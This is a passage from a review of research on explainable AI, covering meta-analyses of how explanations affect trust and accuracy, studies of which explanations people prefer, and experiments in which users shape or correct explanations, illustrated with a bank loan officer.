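These are professionals' expectations, not measurements of how their trust changed. A loan officer who has seen the outcomes of several hundred of the AI's ratings may have stopped reading its reasons, even when they would show that it used the wrong income for an applicant.

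## What the pooled studies show

Many of these experiments were too small to detect a modest effect. A meta-analysis addresses this by averaging the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Studies use different scales, so researchers first convert the results to a common unit. For a comparison of two groups, this is usually the standardised mean difference, the gap between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Hedges' *g* is a version that corrects for small samples.

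Pooling studies reduces the error due to chance, but it can't correct flaws that the studies share. If most of them use low stakes and invented errors, the average reflects those conditions. An average can also hide effects in opposite directions, so meta-analyses report heterogeneity, often as *I*², the percentage of the variation between results that chance does not explain.

### Explainability and trust

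Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218) between how explainable an AI system is and how much people trust it. They call this moderate, but it is weak on the scale they use and means explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Heterogeneity was high (*I*² = 78.3%), and the published spread suggests that the true correlation in a new setting could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4. Thirty of the 90 studies used qualitative methods, although the stated criteria excluded such studies.

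A correlation between trust and explainability does not measure how adding an explanation affects trust. The car-price experiment by Matschak and colleagues illustrated that people who like a system may rate it highly on everything, whether or not its explanations make a difference. Loan officers' ratings of trust and explainability could therefore correlate even if they all saw the same reasons and removing those reasons would change nobody's trust.

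If all 90 studies had been experiments with two equal groups, the pooled correlation of 0.196 would mean that explanations raised trust by about 0.4 standard deviations. With 298 people, the student drop-out experiment by Spillner and colleagues would probably have detected an effect that large, but it found no overall change in reported trust. The pooled correlation is probably a poor guide to how much trust a bank would gain by adding explanations.

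### Explanations and accuracy

Meta-analyses of accuracy provide stronger evidence, because they compare groups who did and did not see explanations. The first, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), covered nine articles. Felix Haag followed with a small one, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), and then a larger one covering 33 studies, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026). The table gives standardised mean differences in accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals.

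| Meta-analysis | Articles | Explained AI against no help | Explained AI against AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2024 | 14 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The 2026 figures come from 4,589 participants in the first comparison and 7,706 in the second. Only the second isolates the effect of the explanation, since people in the first also gained the AI's advice. Reviews that only count successes can mix the effect of the explanation with that of the advice. Ud Din and colleagues report that diagnosis improved in 23 of 34 medical imaging studies, but in at least one of those 23, on neurosurgery, the improvement came from the AI's help and its explanations together.

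An effect of 0.09 standard deviations is tiny in practice. If loan officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, explanations would raise the average by 0.9 points. A randomly chosen officer with explanations would outscore one without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

Even that 0.9-point gain could come from people following the AI more often rather than judging its advice better. If the AI is right 80% of the time, people would gain as much by following both its right and wrong advice 1.5 percentage points more often.

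Individual settings may differ a lot from the average. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in another experiment could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so explanations could do real harm in one setting and real good in another. Results appear to vary less in Haag's later data. Heterogeneity was 50% in the comparison with AI alone and fell to 15% when Haag removed five outliers from the 68 results.

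### Weak studies and kinds of explanation

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its methods distorted the result. The most common problem was that researchers did not report how they assigned people to groups. Some also dropped participants after assigning them. The effect in the comparison with AI alone was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk.

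Only four of the 33 studies were in the high-risk group, so the estimate for that group is rough. In the 2024 version, the estimates do not rise steadily across the risk groups (0.07, −0.02 and 0.38), but the high-risk estimate is again the largest. Without the high-risk studies, the overall 2026 estimate drops to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant (−0.01 to 0.15). If the five outliers are removed instead, it is 0.10 and still significant. Whether the average effect differs from zero therefore depends on which studies are included, but it is very small either way.

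The kind of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature importance, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the first differed significantly from zero, but the three did not differ significantly from each other (*p* = 0.49). In the 2024 version the order was nearly the reverse, with similar cases at 0.18, counterfactuals at 0.17 and feature importance at 0.06. The ranking is probably noise, since it changed this much when more studies were added.

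Haag suspects that the kind of explanation matters less than how well it fits the task. A counterfactual may help a loan officer tell an applicant how to qualify next time, but it may slow her down when she has forty files to sort. The meta-analysis could not test this because it did not code how well each explanation suited its task. It also covered only decisions with a right and a wrong answer, and left out decision time and calibration.

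### Beating the better of the two

A stricter test is whether a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied this test to 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The shortfall was about the same with explanations (0.25) as without them (0.21).

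What did matter was who was better at the task. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments in the data used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
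| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, explanations are hard to make useful, because the people who most need help spotting the AI's errors are the least able to use it.

### Learning from outcomes

People might acquire that skill if they found out how their decisions turned out. Suppose the AI rates 100 applications and gets 80 right. In 60 cases its main reason is debt, and it gets 57 of them right. In the other 40 its main reason is income, and it gets only 23 right. The officer, deciding alone, would get 28 of those 40 right. If she follows the AI on debt and decides for herself on income, she gets 85 right, five more than the AI. To discover this rule, she needs the reasons to sort the cases into two groups and the outcomes to see which group contains most of the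 errors.

Few experiments allow this kind of learning. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that only ten had told participants the right answers as they worked. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice. If the AI is right 80% of the time, participants in such a session have about six errors to learn from.

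Among results with explanations, Berger and colleagues compared those with and without feedback, again measuring performance against the better of person and AI. With feedback, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.30, 95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48). Without it, they did clearly worse (*g* = −0.31, −0.48 to −0.11). The difference of 0.60 (0 to 0.94) is associated with feedback and doesn't measure the effect of explanations, which were present in both groups. Among results without explanations, there was no good evidence that feedback made a difference.

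This is a promising lead, but the evidence for it is limited. None of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The direction of the effect stayed the same when the researchers controlled for other study characteristics one at a time. But only 24 results, from four papers, involved both feedback and explanations.

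Two of those four studies fit the theory poorly. In the 2021 paper by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice even when it was wrong. In the other, by Alufaisan and colleagues, explanations had the most harmful effect that Schemmer and colleagues found in any comparison with AI alone. A person and an AI together can outperform either one alone even when the explanations contribute nothing. Explanations also did not improve accuracy in the later experiment by Marusich and colleagues, which gave feedback after every case, though its 20 cases may have been too few for people to learn much about the AI's errors.

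A proper test would randomly assign people to get explanations, feedback, both or neither, and run long enough for them to encounter dozens of AI errors. The result would be hard to apply to lending. Berger and colleagues note that feedback helps less when it is noisy or delayed, and a loan can take years to go bad. A loan officer also never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid, so she can't discover that the AI was wrong to call them high risk.

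### Why trust and accuracy come apart

The pooled results on trust and accuracy are compatible, because an explanation can make people think better of a system, and even follow its advice more often, without helping them tell good advice from bad.

The links from explainability to trust and from trust to reliance are also weak. In two of the experiments described earlier, reported trust correlated with following the AI at 0.25 and 0.425. If explainability affected reliance only through trust, the correlation of 0.196 that Atf and Lewis found between explainability and trust would imply a correlation of only 0.05 to 0.08 between explainability and reliance. A vendor could truthfully report that users who find its system explainable trust it more, even if a bank that bought the system saw no change in its bad loans.

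### What the averages leave out

None of these meta-analyses coded whether the explanations were tailored. Vaccaro and colleagues recorded only whether there was an explanation. Haag compared kinds of explanation, and Berger and colleagues added features such as feedback, practice and payment. In the 2024 version, Haag suggested, as a possible reason for the disappointing results, that good support may need more tailoring to the user and the case.

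The closest pooled evidence is on product recommendations. *The Impact of Trust and Recommendation Quality* (Ebrahimi, Ghasemaghaei and Benbasat, 2022) compared systems that ask shoppers about their preferences with systems that infer them from data. The comparison is relevant to how systems can learn what people want, but it concerns the recommendations themselves rather than how systems explain them.

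The small average effect is not evidence for or against tailoring. If five of the 68 results in Haag's comparison with AI alone had come from tailored explanations, and all results had equal weight, the overall average would be 0.09 whether those five averaged 0.40 and the rest 0.07, or the five averaged −0.20 and the rest 0.11.

The average is more useful for estimating how many people a study of tailoring needs. If the gain in trust from a standard explanation to a tailored one is no larger than the gain from no explanation to a standard one, an experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 50 people in each group, an experiment could reliably detect only a gain of more than half a standard deviation, which is about six times as large.

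## Which explanations people want, and who wants which

A system can tailor explanations to people's preferences only if it can measure those preferences and they stay fairly stable. The preferences also need to be worth following. A loan officer may prefer the explanation that is quickest to read, or the one that makes her most comfortable with her decision, even though a different one would have shown her that the AI was wrong.

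### Ratings, rankings and choices

The simplest way to find out which explanations people prefer is to ask them to rate each one, for example from 1 to 5. But someone can give every explanation a 5, and two people who like an explanation equally may rate it differently. Ranking forces people to choose, but it doesn't show how much they prefer the first explanation to the second, or whether they like any of them.

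Neither method shows which feature of an explanation people like. If the officer prefers a long list of specific reasons to a short list of vague ones, she may care about the length, the detail or both. Conjoint analysis, which comes from marketing research, separates the two by varying several attributes at once. People choose repeatedly between two bundles of attributes, and researchers infer the value of each attribute from their choices. According to *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), the method assumes that every option has some hidden value to a person, who picks the option with the highest value.

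Choices of this kind can also show what people would give up for an explanation, which a rating such as 4 out of 5 for "explains its decisions" cannot. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), respondents choose eight times between two hiring systems that differ in six ways, including whether the system explains its decisions and whether it makes errors in 10%, 20% or 30% of cases. In an invented example, an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to choose a system, and an error rate 10 points higher makes them 20 points less likely to choose it. They would then accept an error rate about five points higher to get an explanation.

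### What consumers chose in 2021

Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, used conjoint analysis on explanations. They varied the format (a counterfactual or a list of the most important factors), the number of factors (three or six) and whether the factors were specific, such as a particular website, or general, such as "sports websites". The lists were either one-sided, with only factors that favoured the decision, or two-sided, with factors that counted against it as well.

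In the first study, 216 Americans made six choices about why someone saw an online advert and six about why a bank refused a loan. In the second, 960 people considered a bank's decision to grant or refuse either a small loan for a laptop or a mortgage. The table shows the average value of each attribute, which researchers call its part-worth. The value for three factors is the negative of the value for six, and the value for general factors is the negative of the value for specific ones.

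| Attribute | Advert | Loan refused (first study) | Laptop loan granted | Mortgage granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | −0.44 | 0.13 | −0.92 | −1.00 |
| One-sided list | 0.77 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Two-sided list | −0.33 | −0.10 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Six factors | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Specific factors | −0.17 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Adding up an explanation's part-worths gives its total value, *V*. In the standard model, the probability that the average respondent chooses explanation A over explanation B is

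1 / (1 + *e*^−(*V*A − *V*B)).

An explanation of a refused loan that gives six general factors scores 0.46 − 0.34 = 0.12, while one in the same format that gives three specific factors scores −0.12. The difference is 0.24, so the average respondent would choose the longer, more general explanation about 56% of the time. If both were specific, they would choose the longer one about 72% of the time.

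People disliked counterfactuals when the bank had granted the loan, but liked them about as much as the lists when it had refused. Ramon and colleagues had predicted this. A refused applicant can use a counterfactual to find out how to succeed next time, whereas a successful one only learns how the application could have failed.

The study asked respondents which explanations a fictional consumer affected by the decision would prefer. A loan officer, who has to decide whether the rating is right, might choose differently. The study also did not measure whether the preferred explanations improved trust or understanding.

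### Six styles in six situations

Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, compared a wider range of styles, using data from 2022. Each of 698 Americans read about one AI decision, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis, a film recommendation or a navigation app's warning of a late arrival. They then ranked six explanations of it: an account of all the causes, a counterfactual, a contrast with someone who got the opposite outcome, a contrast with the person's own past, and two comparisons with people who got the same outcome.

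Overall, people ranked the complete explanation highest on every measure, including trust and how well it helped them understand. Most of the shorter styles made it easier to pick out the important information, but people did not feel they understood the decision better. This finding, like the preference for six factors over three, counts against the argument, which draws on Miller's review, that AI explanations should be selective because human ones are. People may select reasons when they explain things to each other and still want a machine to show them everything. But they might not read it all, since participants in Spillner and colleagues' study spent little time on explanations.

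The main exception was the refused loan, where the counterfactual and the contrast with a successful applicant were the most popular. For the late arrival, a contrast with an ordinary trip was about as popular as the complete explanation.

The participants' comments suggest that some judged an explanation by whether it matched their own views. In 135 of the 698 responses, people named factors they thought were important or irrelevant. "Income matters," one wrote about the loan. Another 32 comments called personal characteristics such as age, gender or marital status useless or irrelevant. A system that followed this preference would leave those factors out of its explanations, which would mislead people if the AI had used them.

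### How far a preference carries over

In Ramon and colleagues' first study, the same 216 people preferred general factors for adverts and specific ones for loans. A system that learned their preferences from adverts would therefore have chosen the wrong kind of explanation for a loan. For loans, how much people liked counterfactual explanations also depended on whether the loan was approved.

Preferences can also depend on what the user expected and how researchers ask. Riveiro and Thill (2022) gave people scenarios involving an AI that classifies text. When its output matched their expectations, people preferred factual explanations, and when it didn't, they preferred explanations of how the system worked. Their preferences also differed between multiple-choice and free-text answers.

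Many of these differences in preference make sense, so the results don't show that preferences are random. A designer could ask separately about granted and refused loans, but "this officer likes counterfactuals" is probably too broad to be useful. None of these studies asked the same people again weeks later to check whether their answers had changed.

### Choosing not to look

Ratings, rankings and hypothetical choices measure stated preferences. Choices with consequences reveal people's preferences more directly, and can differ from what people say they prefer. For example, someone may say that banks should explain their decisions, then decline to read an explanation.

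Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, observed such choices in an experiment on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. Participants acted as loan officers and considered two unemployed borrowers, one rated low risk by an AI and the other high risk. They could follow the AI and favour the low-risk borrower, or override it and treat both equally. In the advance plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), Chan aimed to recruit 2,500 participants and tell them that the lender would carry out the decision of anyone whose response was randomly drawn.

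Half the participants were due a fixed bonus, while the rest earned a bonus only if the borrower repaid. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, the fixed bonus was $0.50 and the repayment bonus was $1.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that when participants had the choice, about 80% looked at the AI's risk scores but only about 45% looked at its explanations. Paying participants for repayment made them more likely to look at the scores but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanations. This increase in avoidance was about 10 points when the experiment drew attention to fairness.

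Chan attributes this to wilful ignorance. An explanation might reveal that the AI had rated a borrower lower for being female or non-White, and someone who wanted the bonus could follow the AI more comfortably without knowing. To test this, Chan replaced race and gender in some versions with an arbitrary detail, whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even. The difference between the two pay groups almost disappeared. It also shrank when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial. If participants had only wanted to save effort, neither change should have mattered much.

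The information they avoided affected decisions. Explanations that revealed a penalty for race or gender made people 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the borrowers equally, a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. People also disapproved of others avoiding this information. Participants could pay a small sum to reduce someone else's bonus, and they imposed 51% higher penalties on people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had affected the rating.

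The result complicates the cost-benefit account of checking, which predicts that people will check more when right answers pay more. Here, money made people less willing to see the explanation, because the explanation could make them feel guilty as well as inform their decision. But the effect of pay was modest and more than half of the participants skipped the explanations, so most of those who skipped them probably had other reasons, such as a lack of interest.

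Revealed preferences therefore have a serious drawback for designers. If a bank based its loan officers' pay on loan repayment, and its system learned from which explanations they opened, the system could learn to stop showing them evidence of discrimination.

### Failing to see what an explanation is worth

Chan's second experiment removed the question of fairness. Participants predicted whether a past applicant had repaid a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, and could buy an explanation naming the main reason for the label. They stated the most they would pay, and the computer then drew a price at random. They bought the explanation at that price only if it was no higher than their offer, so they had no reason to understate or exaggerate what they would pay.

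The applicant had been out of work for two years. After making a first offer, participants learned privately that the applicant had spent that time in full-time training. The AI lacked this information and had been trained on data in which such gaps usually meant that someone had lost their job. The explanation was now more useful, because it gave participants good reason to doubt the label if it named the employment gap, but not otherwise.

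A made-up example shows how much the explanation could help. Suppose the gap is the main reason for half of such labels, and in those cases people who trained during the gap repay 70% of the time. When something else is the main reason, applicants repay 20% of the time. For someone who knows about the training but not the AI's reason, the chance of repayment is 45%, so the best guess is "default", which is right 55% of the time. Someone who also knows the reason can guess "repaid" when it is the gap and "default" otherwise, and will be right 75% of the time.

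Yet the amount people were willing to pay fell by 25.6% after they learned about the training, perhaps because they felt they already had the information they needed. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when a short tutorial took them through the two possible cases. In the plan for this experiment, *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), everyone first makes the offer without the private information, so some of the fall could come from boredom at being asked twice. The tutorial's effect suggests that faulty reasoning was at least part of the cause.

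The loan officer who has heard that an applicant's employer is about to close is in a similar position. She needs to know whether the AI's rating depended on his job, but she may feel that the rumour makes the explanation unnecessary. Chen, Gao and Liang found that people who saw an AI's reasoning made less use of their private information. Chan's result suggests that the benefit of combining the two can also be lost because people with private information may not ask for the reasoning.

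### Whether traits predict who benefits

If people's own choices are a poor guide, a system might use their traits instead. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024), Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues looked for useful traits. They asked 149 people to review comments that an AI had classified as toxic or not, with the ten most influential words highlighted in each. Participants had 20 minutes and could correct the AI. The researchers recorded each participant's age, gender, experience with AI and five broad personality traits.

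None of these reliably predicted how much people trusted the system or how actively they engaged with it. Only age and openness to new ideas were related to people's scores on a 15-point test of how well they understood it. A person 30 years older scored about 1.7 points lower on average, and more open people also scored lower. Age and personality together explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Nimmo and colleagues suspect that the surprising result for openness came from their short questionnaire, which measures that trait poorly.

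They conclude that ordinary users may be more alike than different, and that researchers should first meet the needs of broad groups such as data scientists, domain experts and regulators. They also point out that few people will fill in a personality questionnaire to use a system once.

This is a reasonable warning against assuming that traits matter, but the study could not test whether tailoring works, because everyone saw the same kind of explanation. Suppose everyone scores 10 with highlighted words, while with written reasons people who enjoy effortful thinking score 12 and others score 8. A study that used only highlighting would find that the trait made no difference, but giving each group its better format would still raise the average from 10 to 11 if the groups were equally large. The finding about age may not help a system choose an explanation either, because older people may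 have scored lower with any kind.

Nimmo and colleagues did not measure need for cognition, which researchers have used to tailor explanations to students. It seems more likely to matter, and *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) tested it with 288 people who each accepted or rejected eight loan applications. One group had no AI, one saw an AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and four others each saw this plus one kind of explanation.

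People with a high need for cognition and people with a low one both ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decision, the explanation second and the AI's prediction and confidence third. The researchers had expected the low group to pay more attention to the prediction and confidence than to the explanation. Among people who saw explanations, need for cognition made no clear difference to accuracy (p = 0.78) or to how hard they found the task (p = 0.47).

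In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) later reanalysed part of the loan data together with data on hiring decisions. This work bears more directly on whether different people need different explanations. They compared explanations of the individual case with explanations of how the model worked in general, such as its rules. When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, explanations of the individual case reduced over-reliance among people with a low need for cognition but increased it among people with a high one. Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking may have used the details to talk themselves into accepting the AI's mistake.

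That pattern would justify tailoring, but the evidence for it is weak, because it comes from only 133 decisions and the result is only just significant (p = 0.041). The published figures all show over-reliance falling among people with a low need for cognition, but they differ on how common it was. The text reports a fall from 28% to 11%, whereas the regression table implies a fall from about 81% to 62% in the hiring task.

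Cau and Spano review earlier findings on need for cognition, which are also inconsistent. In one study of music recommendations, explanations made people with a low need for cognition more confident in their playlists and people with a high need less confident. A follow-up by the same group found no effect of the trait on how people perceived explanations. A bank would therefore currently have little basis for using this trait to choose which explanation to give each officer.

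Cognitive style may be a better guide to what people want. Ramon and colleagues gave respondents three short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Other things being equal, the average respondent in the first study would have chosen specific factors over general ones to explain a refused loan about 66% of the time. Someone whose puzzle score was one standard deviation higher would have done so about 75% of the time. But the study did not test whether specific factors helped these people more.

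### Wanting, understanding and benefiting

How well people think they understand a system can be almost unrelated to how well they do. In Nimmo and colleagues' study, the correlation between participants' self-rated understanding of the AI and their test scores was 0.014. Participants who thought they understood the AI tended to trust it slightly more (a correlation of 0.204), but trust was almost unrelated to test scores (0.029). A system that asked people which explanations made sense to them, then showed more of those, might raise their trust without improving their understanding.

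An explanation can be useful even when people find it hard to understand. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, people rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature importance, yet decided about as accurately with them. An exploratory analysis linked counterfactuals to better decisions, apparently mostly in cases where the AI was wrong. The comparison was with people who had no AI, so the explanations may not account for all of the improvement. In a driving study, *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), the formats people preferred were not the ones they performed best with.

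When two explanations work equally well, giving the officer the one she prefers has no drawback and may make her more willing to read it. But it is hard to tell whether they work equally well for her. If she would catch 60% of the AI's errors with one explanation and 40% with the other, the bank would need to observe her on about 95 errors with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, that means about 950 applications in total, and the bank would have to wait for the loans to be repaid or go bad before it knew which ratings were errors. Asking her which explanation she likes takes a minute, which helps to explain why designers are tempted to use preferences instead of measuring performance.

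## Experiments in which users correct or shape the explanation

Users can tell a system which reasons matter to them, or correct the reasons it gives, instead of choosing between ready-made explanations. The loan officer might mark repayment history as relevant and the applicant's postcode as irrelevant in ten old applications, and the system would then adjust its explanations of new applications.

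A user who helps shape an AI system's explanations may trust it more afterwards because she likes being asked, because she is reassured to see the system respond, or because the new explanations are more useful. A bank using the system would want to know which, because only better explanations would help her notice the AI's mistakes. Most experiments mix at least two of these effects.

### From marked words to greyed-out words

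Lai and colleagues, who argued that AI explanations should be selective, tested the idea on film reviews. An AI helped participants judge whether each review was positive or negative. The researchers trained it on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it was right 85.2% of the time. LIME identified the ten words that most influenced each prediction. The screen highlighted these words in blue if they pointed to a positive review and in red if they pointed to a negative one, with darker shades for more influential words.

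To find out what people considered relevant, the researchers showed them ten reviews whose important words also appeared in many other reviews. Some participants wrote down the words they would use to judge each review. Others saw the words the AI had highlighted and said whether they agreed that each was important.

The next step was to predict which words the same person would find relevant in other reviews. The researchers represented each word by an embedding, a list of 100 numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. If *x*₁ to *x*₁₀₀ are a word's numbers, the predicted probability that the person finds it relevant is

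1 / (1 + *e*^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₀₀*x*₁₀₀)).

This method is called logistic regression. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the probability is high for words the person marked as relevant and low for an equal number of other words, picked at random. If someone marked "excellent", "superb" would probably also get a high probability. Lai and colleagues did not use the words that people had explicitly rejected. People tended to reject any word that pointed against the overall verdict on a review, even if it was relevant.

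Finally, the system greyed out the highlighted words that it predicted the person would find irrelevant. The AI's prediction stayed the same.

Removing those words would have made the explanations less faithful. Suppose the AI rated a review as positive mainly because of the words "this" and "story", and only slightly because of "great". If the screen showed only "great", the AI would appear to have had a good reason. Greying out the other words keeps the full list on the screen, although readers may still overlook them. Where faithfulness is critical, Lai and colleagues suggest leaving the original highlighting unchanged and adding marks to the relevant words.

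The method also assumes that a word is equally relevant in every review. A similar assumption is a bigger problem for loans, where a missed payment might matter a great deal for an applicant who is heavily in debt and very little for one who isn't.

### Explanations built from a person's own input

In the first study, 118 people judged 20 new reviews, and the AI was right about half of them. One group saw the original explanations and gave no input. The other two saw selective explanations, based either on words they had written down or on their reactions to the AI's words.

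Both groups that gave input rated the AI as more helpful, said it made the task easier and felt more comfortable with the idea of using it to choose films. They also felt they understood it better, though for people who had written their own words this result was borderline (p = 0.05). But they found the study more mentally demanding, probably because giving input took extra work. Neither accuracy (p = 0.09) nor over-reliance (p = 0.06) changed significantly, and people who had written their own words did slightly worse on both.

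Those people had given the system little to learn from, because they wrote down only about 11 different words each, whereas people who reacted to the AI's words approved about 52. The ten words they chose most often were all positive, such as "masterpiece" and "beautiful", and the system then greyed out useful words such as "best" and "like". In one positive review that the AI had wrongly rated as negative, the system left "this" and "to" highlighted as signs of a negative opinion. A bank that wanted to know its officers' decision criteria would probably learn more by asking them to react to a list of reasons than by asking them to write their own.

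Neither this study nor the next used a standard trust scale. The item closest to a measure of trust was whether people would feel comfortable using the AI to find positive or negative reviews when choosing a film, and someone could agree merely because it sounded convenient.

### Explanations built from a panel's input

In the second study, 161 new participants gave no input. The system greyed out words based on a majority vote of the roughly 40 people who had reacted to the AI's words in the first study. The explanations therefore reflected earlier participants' preferences but were no longer personalised, because everyone who read a given review saw the same words greyed out.

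The researchers also changed how they chose the reviews. Everyone in the first study had judged the same 20, and most of the mistakes came from two of them. In the second study, about half the participants judged those 20 reviews, while each of the others got a different random selection. The AI was still right about half the time. The table shows the results for the random selections.

| | Original explanations | Selective explanations |
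|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Over-reliance | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Under-reliance (calculated from the published figures) | 6.4% | 4.9% |

The changes in accuracy and over-reliance were statistically significant. People with selective explanations rejected more of the AI's wrong predictions without rejecting more of its right ones, which tailoring must do to improve calibration. The gain would be smaller in ordinary use, where the AI makes fewer mistakes. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 85.2% of the time, their accuracy would rise from about 88% to about 91%.

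Greying out seems to have worked by removing misleading evidence. When the AI was wrong, the share of highlighted words that pointed to the correct answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. But in the first study, when the system used people's reactions, the words it greyed out most often included "this", "is", "and" and "movie". A fixed list of common words might have removed many of these without anyone stating a preference. Lai and colleagues did not test such a list, so the benefit may have come from tidier explanations rather than people's preferences.

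On the original 20 reviews, the panel's explanations neither improved accuracy nor reduced over-reliance, and the trend was slightly negative. Lai and colleagues blame that set of reviews, and they may be right, since random selections cover a much wider range. However, they switched to random selections only after the first study had found no benefit, and each group had only about 40 people. Another experiment should replicate the result before anyone relies on it.

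The studies also can't show whether a panel's input is better than a person's own, because the researchers never tested individual input on random selections. The panel's explanations did not make the task more demanding, and a majority vote cancels out one person's careless answers. But that vote would also overrule a loan officer who knew something her colleagues did not. Almost anyone can tell which words matter in a film review, but a panel that knew little about lending might grey out the reason that would have exposed a mistake. Lai and colleagues suggest using experts for such tasks.

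### Whether people liked the explanations or having a say

People again felt they understood the AI better with the panel's explanations, but they did not find it more useful. Lai and colleagues infer that the higher usefulness ratings in the first study came from giving input and having some control, rather than from the selective explanations themselves.

This is plausible but not established. A result that is significant in one study and not in another may reflect chance, and the researchers did not test the difference directly. Unlike the comparison group, the people who gave input had also practised on ten reviews, and their explanations reflected their own choices rather than a majority's. Neither study tested the effect of letting people give input but still showing them the standard explanations.

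*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) came closer to such a test by collecting feedback but never using it. Participants imagined that they had to sort their boss's emails into hockey and baseball. They reviewed a model's predictions for 20 emails, and half of them also saw the three most influential words highlighted. A third of the participants gave the model no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected each prediction, and a third named three words that the model should look for. The researchers said that the model would use the feedback only after all 20 emails, so nobody expected it to respond sooner.

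In the first experiment, with 178 people, the model was about 76% accurate. Both kinds of feedback raised trust, measured by a single statement about whether participants would trust the model to sort the emails. Explanations lowered trust, apparently because they drew attention to the poorly chosen words the model relied on. Participants especially disliked seeing bad reasons without being able to object to them. Among people who saw explanations but could not give feedback, 73% expected to be frustrated using the model, compared with 48% of those who saw explanations and could suggest better words.

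Some of the extra trust may have come from people expecting the model to improve. Of those who gave feedback, 82% thought the model would now correctly label an email that it had got wrong. When the researchers applied the feedback after the experiment, the model's accuracy did rise, to 83.6% with corrected labels and 86.2% with suggested words. But 53% of the people who had given no feedback also expected the model to correct itself, many because they believed that such systems learn simply by being used.

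In the second experiment, 180 people reviewed a model that was about 94% accurate, and feedback no longer had a clear overall effect on trust. People who had to suggest words without seeing which ones the model used trusted it less than people who gave no feedback and saw no explanation. So if a bank's model is already good, asking officers to list the reasons it should use without showing them the reasons it does use could make them trust it less.

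Other research supports the idea that people value having a say. *When AI Moderates Online Content* (2022) reports a 676-person experiment on AI that flags hate speech and signs of suicidal thoughts. Users who could give feedback to the algorithm trusted it more because they felt a greater sense of agency. The bike-rental experiment by Bohlen and colleagues also supports this idea, although it gave people control over the advice rather than the explanation.

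### When correcting a system lowers trust

Giving feedback can also reduce trust. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people 90 pictures in which a simulated AI had drawn boxes around human faces. One group only reported whether the boxes were right. The other group also had to correct them by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones, and believed the AI would learn from these corrections after each round of 30 pictures.

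Honeycutt and colleagues had expected trust to depend on how the AI responded to users' input, because earlier research on human teams had found that people trusted leaders more if the leaders considered their input and less if they ignored it. The researchers therefore made the AI's accuracy rise from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some participants, stay at 80% for others and fall from 90% to 70% for the rest.

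People who corrected the boxes trusted the AI less, by about 0.45 standard deviations, and thought it was less accurate, whether the AI improved or got worse. People noticed when the AI improved, but this didn't significantly raise their trust. Those who saw it improve were more likely than those who saw constant accuracy to agree that it had used their corrections properly.

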